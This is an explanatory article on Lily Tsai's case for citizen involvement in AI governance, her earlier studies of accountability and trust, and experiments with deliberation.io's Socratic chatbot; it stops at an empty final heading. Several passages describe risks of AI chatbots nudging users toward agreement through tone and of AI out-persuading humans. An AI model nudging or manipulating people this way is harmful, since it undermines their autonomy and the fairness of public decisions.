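# Lily Tsai on the role of citizens in governing AI

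## Lily Tsai's case for involving citizens

Lily Tsai is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how communities make decisions and why their members accept the results. Since 2024 she has also published on artificial intelligence (AI). Tsai argues that designers should build AI systems around democratic values, and that ordinary citizens should take a direct part in public decisions, using online tools that let many people reason with one another. Most of this work is about using AI to aid public discussion, though a smaller part is about who should control AI.

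Tsai is MIT's Ford Professor of Political Science and a former chair of its faculty, according to her MIT Political Science staff profile, *Lily L. Tsai*. In 2016 she founded the MIT Governance Lab (MIT GOV/LAB), which works with policymakers and practitioners to study governance and civic engagement. Her two books are *Accountability without Democracy*, on public services in rural China, and *When People Want Punishment*, on the popularity of authoritarian rule. Accountability is the power of people affected by a decision to demand reasons for it and to reward or punish those who made it.

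Tsai has done fieldwork in Kenya, Tanzania, Liberia, the Philippines and rural China, and at town hall meetings in Hagerstown, Maryland. She wanted to know why people go along with collective decisions they disagree with, according to *Lily Tsai*, an MIT profile by Thielman. This is the problem of legitimacy, which here means that even people who disagree with a collective decision accept it as rightful. Tsai told Thielman that people's views almost always change at least slightly when they talk in person. In much of her work on AI, she studies whether talking on a screen can also change people's views.

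In the first AI paper, *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms* (March 2024), Tsai, Pentland and colleagues proposed a framework for judging how generative AI could improve or damage online deliberation. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and weigh other views before a collective decision. A deliberative platform is an online service built for deliberation on policy questions, unlike a survey, which only collects answers, or a social network, where users have no collective decision to reach. MIT GOV/LAB and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab have built an open-source platform called deliberation.io. Tsai's team has also designed a chatbot for Socratic dialogue, which asks people to state the reasons for their position.

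### Governance of AI and governance with AI

On April 30, 2024, Tsai spoke at a Boston Global Forum conference, following the MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland. Pentland gave a history of AI in which successive waves of the technology brought efficiency but also weakened local communities. Tsai then said she would turn from "the governance of AI" to "governance with AI". The transcript is in Pentland and Tsai's *Creating New Models for a Better World with AI* (2024).

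Governance of AI covers decisions about how AI is built, used and regulated, and about who makes those decisions. A legislature debating whether AI developers need a license is governing AI, even if it uses no AI itself. Governance with AI is the use of AI tools in public decision-making on any subject, such as a town using a language model to summarize residents' comments on a bus route.

Whether AI can help public debate and whether the public should control AI are separate questions. A chatbot might help parents discuss school reform, but that would not settle whether parents should have any say over the company that made it. Someone could also want strong public control of AI and want AI kept out of public debate. Bailey Flanigan, an MIT colleague of Tsai's, has expressed doubts about AI in public debate. At a forum in May 2026, Flanigan was skeptical of using AI to reach consensus faster,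 saying that speed sacrifices the procedures and rituals through which people come together to decide. The remark appears in *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*, a report by MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences.

Nearly everything Tsai has said about AI is about governance with AI, including the April talk, the framework paper, the work on chatbots and moderators, and the long essay that sets out her case most fully. Three statements are at least partly about governance of AI. Tsai has called for public control of civic platforms, written that technologies affecting the public should be accountable to the public, and said what AI designers ought to know. A pilot in Washington, DC, involved both, since it used a deliberative platform to ask residents about AI policy.

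### The argument for wider participation

Tsai and Pentland (2024) wrote the long essay, *Rediscovering the Pleasures of Pluralism*. It appeared in the Digitalist Papers, a Stanford collection on AI and democracy that Pentland helped edit, as Volokh notes in *The Digitalist Papers (on AI and Democracy in America) Now Out*.

*Rediscovering the Pleasures of Pluralism* opens with the historical premise that early human groups were small, lived close together and could settle common questions by talking. Once groups had to coordinate over longer distances, travel was expensive, so each clan sent a representative. Representatives' interests could diverge from those of the people at home, which made room for corruption and for elite capture, in which a powerful few bend public decisions to their own benefit. Tsai said in the April talk that this also happens with democratically elected representatives.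 Today very large numbers of people can communicate and decide on a single platform, which Tsai and Pentland see as a new opportunity for direct democracy.

This history explains why representation began better than it explains why it has lasted. Cheap communication means that citizens no longer have to travel to take part, but somebody still has to take the time to read the budget. Voters can also dismiss a representative who decides badly, which is impossible when the decision was made by a crowd. So the premise is a good reason to give citizens a larger part in decisions, but a weaker reason to do without representatives.

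Giving citizens a larger role is worthwhile only if they decide well. Tsai and Pentland point to quantitative experiments on digital networks, some with tens of millions of people, which suggest that large networks of non-experts can make practical, productive decisions and act on them together. They say this requires people and communities with similar concerns to have shared knowledge, as well as information about their recent actions and the results. Tsai cited the same research in the April talk but didn't mention these conditions, without which the claim is much weaker.

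Both conditions are easy to meet in a neighborhood. Residents of the same street know which shops stand empty, and if the town tries a remedy, they can see within a year whether the shops have filled. The conditions are harder to meet for technical questions about AI, such as whether a developer has tested a new model enough to release it. Most people have no shared knowledge of how such tests work, and the developer holds most of the results. Information on outcomes is also limited. There are no past outcomes for a catastrophe that has never happened, and other harms from AI can be slow to appear and hard to trace to one system. By the time they are clear, the developer may have replaced the model.

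Citizens could ask a chatbot to fill the gap, but that may not give them shared knowledge. At the May 2026 forum, Chara Podimata, also of MIT, presented a study of 12 major models during the 2024 US presidential election season. According to MIT SHASS, the models' responses varied dramatically with users' stated demographics and political leanings. Two neighbors who prepared for the same debate with the same chatbot could therefore arrive with different facts. But an audit like Podimata's supplies the kind of information on outcomes that the second condition requires, and anyone can read the results.

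The conditions are closer to being met for other questions about AI. People know from experience whether they would accept an automated decision on a benefits claim, and they can say who should answer for a mistake. The experiments therefore lend some support to letting citizens decide which uses of AI are acceptable, but little to letting them decide on technical safety unless someone first collects the evidence and presents it to the participants.

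### Why people stay away

Citizens who could decide well may still not take part. Tsai and Pentland trace part of the problem to Americans' long shift of attention from local to national politics. Party allegiance now overlaps with religion, race and neighborhood, forming what they call partisan "mega-identities", which give Americans many reasons to keep their distance from the other side. Since the 1970s, the churches, unions and fraternal organizations that used to connect people across these divisions have declined. Many people now pay a professional organization to act for them, known as "checkbook participation", and have lost regular practice in meetings where a group must reach a decision. They still discuss politics online, but they don't have to reach agreement there.

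On this account, social media made confrontation faster, more widespread and more emotionally intense, though it did not create polarization. Users responded by retreating to like-minded company or joining the fight. Tsai and Pentland cite Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who compared discussing politics on Facebook to discussing it in a nightclub. On a panel at Davos in 2024, Tsai said that a "moderate majority", worn out by online quarrels and afraid of being scapegoated, may drop out of public debate altogether. She asked for online spaces that are "slower, cooler and less viral", as Werner reports in *Generative AI and Our Political Life*. Tsai also told Thielman that, according to an MIT student, students leave the channel when a topic gets heated online and leave the room when it happens in person.

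The student's second remark complicates the argument, because if people also walk out of physical rooms, website design can be only part of the cause. The decline of associations also began well before social media existed. Tsai and Pentland accept this, so they also favor reviving local engagement, but they doubt that it would be enough. Many American towns and neighborhoods effectively have one party, and more local politics there could harden existing blocs, so they want connections between localities as well.

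The last premise is that better-designed spaces could bring people back. In *Toward building deliberative digital media*, a companion paper from the same year, Pentland and Tsai suggest that evidence-based design could reduce many of the problems of misinformation and polarization, and that deliberative digital media may then become possible. In 2024 this was a hypothesis about design, and its most distinctive part concerned the distance between a participant and the argument.

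### Watching before joining

Tsai and Pentland say a platform's design must first make people want to talk and work with each other, and then make them want to understand one another's concerns. They propose "reserved" participation, which lets a person watch before joining in and go back to watching at any time.

Their model is the town square, where a person who found the argument too loud could step back, start a side conversation and keep listening in case the main debate became worth rejoining. On online platforms, however, a user is either out of the channel or in it and exposed to whatever anyone posts.

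In the April talk Tsai used the balcony to make the same point. Someone on an apartment balcony can follow events in the street and decide whether to get involved. Tsai called this "reserved sociability" and cited the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who observed that people enjoy the diversity of city life until it pushes them too close together, and then they withdraw into their homes. Bernardo Zacka, another MIT political scientist, had used the same phrase in a newspaper essay on the balconies of Beirut, written during the COVID-19 lockdowns. From a balcony there, a person can watch a dispute in the street and still stay out of it.

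A digital balcony would consist of fairly ordinary features. In her half of the April event, Tsai mentioned summaries and visualizations, which let users follow a discussion from different vantage points and choose when to enter, and identity checks, which confirm that each participant is a real person entitled to take part without revealing their identity to the others. She gave two existing platforms as examples: Pol.is, which many organizers of public deliberation already use, and the School of Possibilities, a Romanian pilot that used AI to help the public discuss how to reform schools. Her team was designing and testing more such features.

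Spectators might pick up some of the shared knowledge that good group decisions require, but they offer no reasons and cast no votes. If most people stay on the balcony, the few who come down will decide for everyone, and they may well be the confident minority who already dominate public meetings. The idea depends on how many spectators eventually join, which neither the square nor the balcony can determine.

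### Testing and public control

Online platforms for civic participation can distort the public decisions they shape. Tsai and Pentland insist that these platforms need rigorous testing, and that public actors should regulate them, operate them or do both, to avoid "unwanted and unintended effects".

Tsai named several such effects in the April talk. A chatbot might nudge people toward agreement just because its tone is friendlier or more authoritative. Software that suggests consensus statements could speed up agreement and crowd out new ideas. Moderation tools might silence some viewpoints more than others, and outsiders might manipulate the discussion. Several of these effects would allow elite capture to return, since whoever chose the model or wrote the moderation rules could gain the kind of influence that Tsai and Pentland fear in unfaithful representatives.

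Zacka's essay contains a parallel argument for public rules. In 2004, Lebanon's parliament changed the construction law to let owners enclose their balconies in glass. Each household that did so gained indoor space, but the street lost some of its social life, and no single household had reason to prevent that. Commercial platforms may face a similar problem if calm discussion benefits the public but reduces traffic.

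Under regulation, a private company runs the forum and a public body checks it. If a government runs the forum itself, it may end up moderating criticism of its own policies and be tempted to moderate too much. MIT GOV/LAB's *Generative AI Democracy Mini Syllabus* warns that people are already suspicious of generative AI, and that using it in government transactions or deliberation could breed distrust of government and of public discourse. Published tests by an outside body would help under either arrangement.

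### AI companies, model values and AI law

The demand for public control applies to platforms for civic participation. Tsai is not known to have commented on any particular AI law, on how governments should regulate frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models), or on who should choose the values those companies train into their models. The closest remark at the April 2024 event came from Pentland, who said that other countries worry about AI that reflects mainly American or Chinese values.

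Tsai's criticism of technology companies has been about those that run social media. According to Werner, she said at Davos that they had "stumbled into creating the perfect conditions for autocrats and demagogues". In *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, she and her co-authors write that, "as with all technologies that affect the public", people want online platforms to be transparent and accountable to the public. Taken literally, that would cover frontier models too, but the paper is about platforms for discussion and principles for designing them, such as respect for users' agency.

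Tsai commented most directly on the design of AI at the May 2026 forum. According to MIT SHASS, she said that AI in many ways runs against the norms and commitments of a healthy democracy, and that designers need to be familiar with the values democracy is based on, including political equality and mutual respect. This duty on designers gives citizens no power over them, since a company could train its engineers in democratic theory and still make every important decision in private.

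## What Tsai's earlier research says about legitimacy, accountability and trust

For decades before she wrote about AI, Tsai studied why members of a community accept decisions they disagree with. Thielman reports that she and her colleagues applied lessons from her research on town hall meetings and village assemblies when they developed deliberation.io. In her two books and a study of Liberia's Ebola epidemic, Tsai also examined why officials serve villagers who can do little to remove them, how a distrusted government can persuade people to follow its rules, and why leaders gain support by punishing wrongdoers. None of the three works is mainly about deliberation, so applying them to AI takes some further inference, and Tsai has done only a little of this herself.

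### Informal accountability in rural China

Some villages in rural China have much better roads and schools than others. In *Accountability without Democracy*, Tsai (2007) asked why some local officials provided these services when the state often lacked the resources to watch them closely and villagers had limited power to choose or remove them. Wealth did not explain the difference, since villages with more industry did not necessarily have better services. The central government introduced elections for village officials in 1988, but these did not reliably improve services either. Tsai points out in the book's *Conclusion* that even a fairly elected official may neglect villagers when the job brings few rewards and losing it is no great hardship.

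Tsai's answer was informal accountability, in which a community's own rules and social pressure take the place of formal checks. It depends on what she calls solidary groups, whose members feel moral obligations to one another. A temple community or a lineage (a set of families with a common ancestor) can be such a group. For informal accountability to work, local officials have to belong to the group, and the group has to include everyone under their authority. Members of a village temple, for example, expect an official who belongs to it to contribute to the group's good. If the whole village belongs, an official who gets a road paved benefits the group and gains moral standing among its members.

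Tsai also presented the research in a journal article, *Solidary Groups, Informal Accountability, and Local Public Goods Provision in Rural China*, which combined case studies with a survey of 316 villages. One chapter of the book, *Lineages and Local Governance*, compares lineages that cover a whole village with lineages that cover only part of one. Both kinds organize themselves similarly and generally include officials, so the comparison comes close to isolating the second condition. Tsai predicted that village-wide lineages would be more likely to improve public services because only their interests coincide with the public's. She concluded that temples and village-wide lineages can reinforce state institutions or substitute for them.

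A village-wide lineage could also help get a road built because relatives may be more willing to pay for it together. In that case, the road would be weak evidence that officials are accountable to anyone. Where one clan holds the village offices, officials can also use clan ties against villagers, by dividing those who resist losing their land.

Tsai is not known to have applied this research to AI. If it does apply, it fits best where the people making decisions about AI live among those affected. Members of a small town's school board who buy an AI tutoring program will meet the parents at the grocery store, whereas the staff of a company whose model has hundreds of millions of users will meet almost none of those users. AI researchers form a professional community with its own norms, but that community leaves out nearly everyone their systems affect, much like a lineage that includes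 only part of a village.

An anonymous deliberative platform does not supply the missing ties. Under the identity checks Tsai has described, participants would not see one another's names. This protects people with unpopular views, but nobody can gain or lose standing among neighbors who don't know who is speaking. Officials could post under their own names, but the participants might still share none of the obligations that made a villager's good opinion worth having. Without such ties, people affected by AI would need formal powers over decision-makers, such as a right to demand their reasons and a way to remove them from their positions.

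### Persuasion during Liberia's Ebola epidemic

The villages Tsai studied already had temples and lineages, but Liberia's government had to win citizens' cooperation within months during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people. Many citizens thought the government was willing to kill them for money. Arthur, Horng and colleagues (2022), in *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, describe a climate of fear, mistrust and denial in which early efforts to make funerals safer and isolate the sick failed. Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017), in *Public health and public trust*, found that people in Monrovia, the capital, who had little trust in the government were much less likely to take precautions at home.

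That finding left open how a distrusted government could win people over. Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020) investigated this question in *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*. In their survey, 38 percent of respondents said that at the start of the epidemic they had believed Ebola was a lie to bring in money for the government. The health ministry first sent its own staff door to door, but they met disbelief and violence. According to one rumor, the government was sending strangers to poison wells. Officials then recruited local volunteers, trained them for a day or two, gave them T-shirts or badges, and sent them around their own communities.

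The survey covered 78 randomly chosen communities in Monrovia in December 2014 and had a response rate of 95 percent. About 40 percent of respondents said government health workers had visited them to talk about Ebola. The researchers compared these people with others in the same community, adjusting for age, education, income, past voting and other characteristics. The health workers had instructions to visit every household in their area but could not reach them all, and the researchers assumed that which households they missed was close to random.

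| Answer | Difference among people visited (percentage points) | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the health ministry | +9 | 27% |
| Believe the ministry is corrupt | −8 | 68% |
| Believe the ministry can provide good healthcare | +1 (not significant) | 35% |
| Went to a banned gathering in the past two weeks | −10 | 23% |
| Broke the curfew in the past two weeks | −1 (not significant) | 11% |
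| Would do what the government says even if they disagree | +9 | 45% |

People who had received a visit were also 26 points more likely to support burial by government workers and 11 points more likely to support cremation, which went against custom. They had a better opinion of the ministry's honesty but about the same opinion of its competence.

This was not a randomized experiment, and people who already liked the government might have been more likely to remember a visit. The researchers therefore interviewed 610 of the respondents again in March 2015. Those who had expressed more trust in December were no more likely to report a visit over the winter. Trust in the ministry rose about 10 points more among people who reported a visit, though the difference was only marginally significant in this smaller sample. Arthur and colleagues note that trust seemed to improve generally as cases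 fell, but that trend can't easily explain a difference between neighbors surveyed at the same time.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring legitimacy, but it measures willingness to obey. Someone might obey a curfew out of fear of the disease or the police without thinking the government had the right to impose it. The follow-up results do not cover willingness to obey, so the December comparison is the only evidence for the nine-point difference.

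### Why people believed the canvassers

Tsai and colleagues concluded from more than 80 interviews across 40 communities that residents came to believe canvassers they could watch and, if necessary, punish. Friendship was an unlikely explanation, since only 30 percent of the people visited had known the canvassers beforehand, and some volunteers were met with insults and stones.

It mattered that residents could watch the canvassers, because rumor had it that they were making money from Ebola. One canvasser replied that if he were selling his neighbors to powerful people, "would I still be wearing slippers?" Others made themselves easier to punish by showing residents where they lived or giving out their phone numbers, so that anyone who had been lied to could find them. One canvasser wrote a phone number on walls all over the community. In MIT Political Science's *How door-to-door canvassing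 slowed an epidemic*, Tsai compares the volunteers to "guarantors for a loan", who in effect co-signed for the government.

Some of this trust then passed to the government. In the West Point slum, canvassers from a local nonprofit met hostility when they first wore health ministry vests. They began wearing the nonprofit's T-shirt three days a week and the vest on the other four, so residents could see that the same people were doing the same work.

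The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the survey results. The interviews were mainly with people who had taken part in the outreach, who described why their neighbors had come to believe them. They may have been right, but canvassers had reason to remember their own openness as what worked.

Tsai has loosely linked outreach to AI. In *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, she and her co-authors observe that outreach to citizens has been associated with higher trust in government and more cooperation, and that online deliberative platforms promise to achieve such goals faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. The Liberian interviews give a reason to doubt that promise. Neighbors needed time to see that a canvasser was not getting rich, and a faster platform may not earn the same credibility. Tsai and her co-authors mention in passing in the Liberia paper that technology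 could make sources accountable, as peer-to-peer lending apps do, but they did not test this.

When a chatbot explains a city's AI policy, angry residents have no one whose house they can visit. But the city could put a named official in charge of what the chatbot tells people, publish that person's phone number and keep a public record of corrections. This would imitate the canvassers' approach, although a city employee several miles away risks less than a neighbor in West Point.

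The study also complicates the case for participation, because the residents had no vote on the curfew or the burial rules. Their support grew after someone credible explained rules that the government had already made. An AI company could likewise hire well-liked local people to win acceptance for a data center or a new product without giving anyone a say. Tsai and colleagues limit their conclusions to authorities acting in the public interest and acknowledge that it is not always good for a government to persuade its citizens.

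### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust a government when they believe it will be honest with them and act in their interest, and it is trustworthy if it actually does so. Tsai and colleagues quote the political theorist Russell Hardin, who wrote that someone is trustworthy when they have an interest in living up to the trust placed in them. One way to create that interest is to let people punish a betrayal. The canvassers had such an interest because their neighbors knew where they lived. Having honest people vouch for it did not give the health ministry the same interest. If the ministry had given the canvassers false information, they would have spread it in good faith and taken the blame.

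The same gap could appear in public benefits, where a decision could have legitimacy, in the sense that people accept it, without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose a city uses an AI system to help decide who receives housing aid, and a well-liked caseworker delivers the results. Most people who are turned down accept the decision as fair. But one family is turned down because the system used an old income record. The letter gives no reasons and the city offers no appeal, so the family never learns of the error and goes without the money.

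If the city gave reasons and let applicants appeal to an official who could reverse the decision, trust might fall for a while because people would start finding mistakes. The system would still deserve more trust than before. A survey showing that residents are satisfied with an AI system is therefore poor evidence that the system treats them well.

This applies to deliberative platforms too. According to research Tsai described to Thielman, the order in which a platform shows people other views may affect whether they see the process as legitimate. But a better order would not correct anyone's income record, and a good discussion of the housing system would help the family only if officials acted on it.

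### Why people support leaders who punish

In the China and Liberia studies, ordinary people could penalize those who let them down. Tsai's second book, *When People Want Punishment* (2021), is about the support leaders gain when they do the punishing themselves. In the chapter *A Retributive Justice Model of Citizen Engagement*, she sets out her theory, which starts from the premise that people want a government to act on moral principles and do not simply defer to whoever has power. Among other things, they expect it to provide retributive justice, the use of punishment to uphold what is fair and right.

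On this view, punishing a corrupt official deters others and also shows the public that the leader shares their idea of right and wrong and is prepared to enforce it. An authoritarian leader can win real support this way while taking away some of the public's liberties. In MIT's *Punishment for the people*, Tsai says that successful authoritarian leaders know how much the public wants "a stable social and moral order", which it may want more than anything else.

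Two of the book's six chapters examine evidence from rural China, and the last discusses dissatisfaction with democracy and punitive populism. Self-interest could explain villagers' support for anticorruption campaigns without a theory about moral order, since villagers may hope to pay fewer bribes. The two explanations differ most clearly when the punishment brings a person no benefit, because Tsai's theory predicts that many people will still approve of it.

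Tsai also argues that the theory helps to explain when programs to promote citizen participation and government accountability are likely to fail. She is not known to have extended this to AI, but it might apply. A program that lets people comment on an AI system may disappoint them if they wanted to see someone punished for the harm it did. In the housing example, the city might dismiss the manager who bought the system, to general approval, but leave the family no better off because it still had not introduced a way to appeal.

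Popular demands for punishment could also fall on people with little power. Residents might strongly favor an AI system that looks for benefit fraud, and want the city to cut off everyone it flags immediately, without a hearing. They could reach that view even in a calm discussion with good information and equal speaking time. Having to give reasons might make some of them reconsider, especially if people whom the system had wrongly flagged were in the room. But there would probably be few such people, and on an anonymous platform the other participants might not know they were there. Tsai and her co-authors write in *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms* that platforms should protect individual rights as well as political equality. In this case, that would mean guaranteeing, before the discussion began, that every claimant would have a hearing and an appeal, and not letting the majority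 vote to remove them.

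## Democratic principles for AI systems, and experiments that test them

In *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, Tsai and five co-authors propose four principles for using AI in public debate. A platform should preserve its users' agency and autonomy; encourage mutual respect; promote fairness, equality and inclusion; and strengthen people's capacity for active citizenship. Few people would object to these principles, so they matter most when they rule something out. Each of the dangers Tsai named in the April 2024 talk would violate at least one of them.

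| Principle | A design that serves it | A design that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and autonomy | A chatbot asks users for their own reasons and offers no opinion | A chatbot nudges users to agree by sounding friendly or authoritative |
| Mutual respect | A tool suggests more civil wording and lets the writer decide | A filter deletes one side's angry comments and keeps the other side's |
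| Fairness, equality and inclusion | A translation tool lets residents take part in their own language | A model with biased training data leaves some groups' points out of its summary |
| Active citizenship | Users read and vote on other people's comments before posting | Software writes users' opinions for them, or offers a consensus before they have discussed alternatives |

The fourth principle is the strictest. Pentland and Tsai write in *Toward building deliberative digital media* that AI should not carry out people's responsibilities as citizens or represent them in policymaking. A program that learned a resident's opinions and voted for her in a city consultation would break this rule, even if it voted as she would have. Tsai also warned in the talk that people who depend too much on AI may stop engaging critically with issues and other views. That warning would also apply to a tool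 that wrote the resident's comment but left the vote to her.

The principles can conflict. A filter that removes rude comments makes a discussion more respectful, but if it was trained mostly on formal writing, it may remove more comments from people who write informally. Suggesting a rewording is safer because the writer can refuse. Pentland and Tsai cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI encouraged people to be civil without changing their opinions.

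The danger of nudging looks more serious now than it did in 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments (the researchers filed their plans before collecting data). Participants talked with either a human persuader or an AI, without being told which, and the AI was more persuasive. A city that had such a model run a discussion would have to trust whoever wrote its instructions.

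### Designers' values and citizens' choices

According to MIT SHASS's report on the May 2026 forum, Tsai wants designers to know the democratic values of agency, political equality, mutual respect, inclusion and autonomy. These are close to the first three principles from 2024. The list leaves out active citizenship, though Tsai was speaking on a panel and may not have meant it to be complete.

A designer who knows these values still has to interpret them. Equality in moderation could mean applying the same rule to every comment or removing about the same share of comments from each group. Tsai's remark implies that the designer would choose between these, but the city could let residents choose before the discussion opens. Who decides matters a good deal for a moderation rule on which reasonable people disagree, but little for a rule that nobody should vote twice.

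Citizens could not choose all the values, though. If a majority voted to exclude a minority from the discussion, later votes on the rules would no longer be fair. One compromise would be to fix the principles in advance and let participants decide how to apply them. Tsai is not known to have proposed this. The organizer of a discussion on deliberation.io makes many of these choices, including which instructions steer the chatbot, according to *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025), which Tsai co-wrote. Anyone can inspect the platform's code, but that does not give participants a vote on how an organizer sets it up.

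*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes nearly the same four principles. Tsai is not an author, so she may not share its other arguments. The paper argues that transparency and accountability serve the four principles but cannot replace them, because accountability helps enforce values but does not determine which values to enforce. That is true, but principles that nobody can enforce depend on the designer's goodwill. Tsai's own studies of officials in China and canvassers in Liberia are about people who had something to lose if they let others down.

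### How deliberation.io works

An organizer, such as a school board, builds a discussion from ready-made modules and sends people a link. Each participant gets a unique code, so the organizer can track answers without names. If the board wants to know whether students should use AI tutors, a parent might first read a page of background and mark a position on a slider.

A chatbot then begins a Socratic dialogue, giving no opinion of its own. If the parent writes that AI tutors will make children lazy, it might ask why she thinks so, or whether this applies to a child who has no other help with homework. Tsai said at the May forum that some people are more comfortable interacting with machines, which could make it easier for them to explain an unpopular view.

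The reasoning behind such a pause comes partly from research on misinformation. Pentland and Tsai note that people share much less false information when a prompt makes them think about accuracy first. They attribute this to the difference between quick, automatic reactions and slower, reflective judgment. But judging whether a headline is true is simpler than judging whether a policy is wise, so the chatbot had to be tested separately.

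Next, the parent might write a comment and vote on other people's. Like Pol.is, the platform limits how much each person can post and doesn't allow direct replies. Pentland and Tsai explain that fights are hard to start without a reply button, and that limits on posting keep a few people from dominating. Pol.is also makes users vote on others' comments before posting, so they learn what other people think. But a parent who sees a factual mistake can't answer it directly or ask the commenter what they meant.

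In a pilot on the order of comments, Pei and colleagues showed some participants comments close to their own views first and very different ones last. Others saw the reverse order or a random one. Compared with random order, starting with similar views made people feel more strongly that the process was legitimate and respectful and that it represented them. But a participant who stopped halfway through that order would have seen mostly views similar to their own.

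The parent can also see a chart of everyone's positions, called Face of the Crowd. Pentland and Tsai argue that partisans often misjudge each other's intentions and become more hostile out of fear. In a study they cite, which tested 25 ways of strengthening democratic attitudes among 32,059 people, correcting such misperceptions reduced support for undemocratic practices. Pei and colleagues tested the chart in a randomized experiment on whether the military should be used against peaceful protest. People who saw it agreed more across party lines that peaceful protest deserves protection, and were more willing to sign a petition or contact a representative. The chart is most useful when people agree more than they realize, since otherwise it may mainly show a minority that it is outnumbered.

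The last feature is policy synthesis, which Enríquez, Pentland and colleagues list among the platform's tools on their project page but not among the modules in their 2025 paper. The closest published test is *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper on Dynamic Deliberation. In this method, an AI writes consensus statements for participants to vote on between rounds of discussion and suggests what to discuss next. Participants had more nuanced discussions and preferred the conversations and the outcomes. The effects were strongest among those who began with the most extreme views.

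Such tools carry the greatest risk of premature consensus. Pentland and Tsai cite work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which people preferred an AI's consensus statement to one written by humans more than 65 percent of the time. They warn that simply presenting the AI's statement may be "leading the witness". Instead, they suggest telling the writer of a comment how many more people might agree with it if the writer changed it in one or two places. This would leave the wording to the writer but still nudge them toward agreement, and it would nudge people with unpopular views most often.

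Pentland and Tsai also suggest a lottery to attract people who rarely take part, with more tickets for those who back a policy that proves popular. This might work, but it would also reward participants for guessing what the majority wants. A parent who thought AI tutors were harmful could improve her chances of winning by voting for them if she expected most people to do the same.

Tsai has done pilot research on AI moderators. She told Thielman that participants in AI-moderated discussions were more likely to say the experience had made them think differently and consider new ideas, perhaps because they saw the moderator as impartial. If that is the reason, the benefit could disappear once people began to suspect the model of favoring one party.

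### The Socratic-dialogue experiments

Tsai said at the May forum that her team's Socratic chatbot "seems to moderate" people's policy positions. The main evidence is *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two preregistered experiments with a total of 5,000 participants. Tsai is not its author. The abstract is in the first person singular, and Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, lists the study as a job market paper, which researchers present when applying for academic posts. But the research came out of a larger project. The registry entry, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), lists seven investigators, including two at MIT, and Tsai co-wrote the platform paper that reports some of the results.

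The topic of the first experiment was whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. The plan was to assign 1,500 participants at random to five equal groups.

| Group | What participants did | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered a chatbot's open-ended questions about their own argument | The full treatment |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences in support of their view, without AI | Whether giving reasons alone is enough |
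| Emotion regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with a chatbot | Whether calming down is enough |
| Grammar correction | Received a chatbot's corrections to their writing | Whether any help from AI is enough |
| Waiting | Waited for two minutes | Whether a pause is enough |

The researchers also varied the pay. Some participants could earn an extra dollar if their argument ranked in the top quarter for thoughtfulness, others could win a 10 percent chance at $10, and the rest received no bonus. The main outcomes were the thoughtfulness of each person's argument and any movement on a scale from −5 to +5. Participants could also vote on comments the researchers had planted and donate to a nonprofit.

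Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than the reflective paragraph, emotion regulation or grammar correction. The comparison with the reflective paragraph is the most informative, because both groups gave reasons for their views but only the Socratic group answered questions. Pei and colleagues call the effects "substantial and economically meaningful" but give no figures in their text. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points in the share of people who shifted, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

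In the registry, Braley dates the first intervention to February 6 to 28, 2025, but the researchers first registered the study on February 26. Unless they started late or had filed a plan elsewhere, they may have collected much of the data before registering, which is a reason for some caution.

The second experiment, planned for 4,000 participants, compared Socratic dialogue with just one alternative, grammar correction, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme views again moved toward the middle. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where the parties already agreed most. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their position, easily influenced by political leaders or rarely in contact with the other party.

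The quality of people's arguments did not explain the moderation, and the chatbot had little effect on issues they had not discussed with it. After a month, only some of the effects remained. Participants in every group felt about equally in control of their opinions, which Enríquez takes as a sign that the chatbot preserved their autonomy.

### Does moderation show better reasoning?

Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts suggests that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives, without making better arguments. Pei and colleagues, however, report that Socratic dialogue made arguments more thoughtful. The findings may differ partly because the measures do. The registered score covered clarity, coherence and depth, but the overall score in the platform paper also includes diversity, so it could rise just because people mentioned more points of view. Considering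 other points of view is still part of reasoning well, even if it doesn't improve the argument.

It is harder to tell why people considered them. Someone who is unsure about voter ID may think of a good objection when the chatbot asks for her reasons. Or she may take the question as a hint that her view is wrong and moderate it. The larger effect among people who are easily influenced by political leaders fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The fact that people felt in control doesn't rule out the second explanation, since they may not notice a nudge.

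Moving toward the middle is also not always an improvement. In the Face of the Crowd experiment, the researchers welcomed stronger agreement that peaceful protest deserves protection. But if someone who firmly opposed using the army against protesters had become unsure after talking to a Socratic chatbot, the same researchers could have counted that as moderation.

Arguing with a chatbot can also moderate people's opinions. The Social Science Research Council summarizes two experiments in which 1,035 US adults talked with chatbots about polarized issues. People whose chatbot argued against them ended up with less extreme views than people who discussed a nonpolitical topic. When the chatbot also asked questions and accepted other positions, participants became warmer toward people who disagreed with them and more aware of the limits of their knowledge. Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce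 Political Polarization* tested three interventions, including conversations with an AI. Each brought people about 10 percentage points closer to moderate positions, with no significant difference between them.

Persuasion can produce the same movement, so a better test of reasoning would have participants state the other side's best argument in terms that side would accept. It would also have them talk with other people, because answering a chatbot alone only prepares them for deliberation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a similar design. Participants reflect with an AI, reflect alone or watch an irrelevant video, and then discuss a policy in groups of three.

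### How long the effects last

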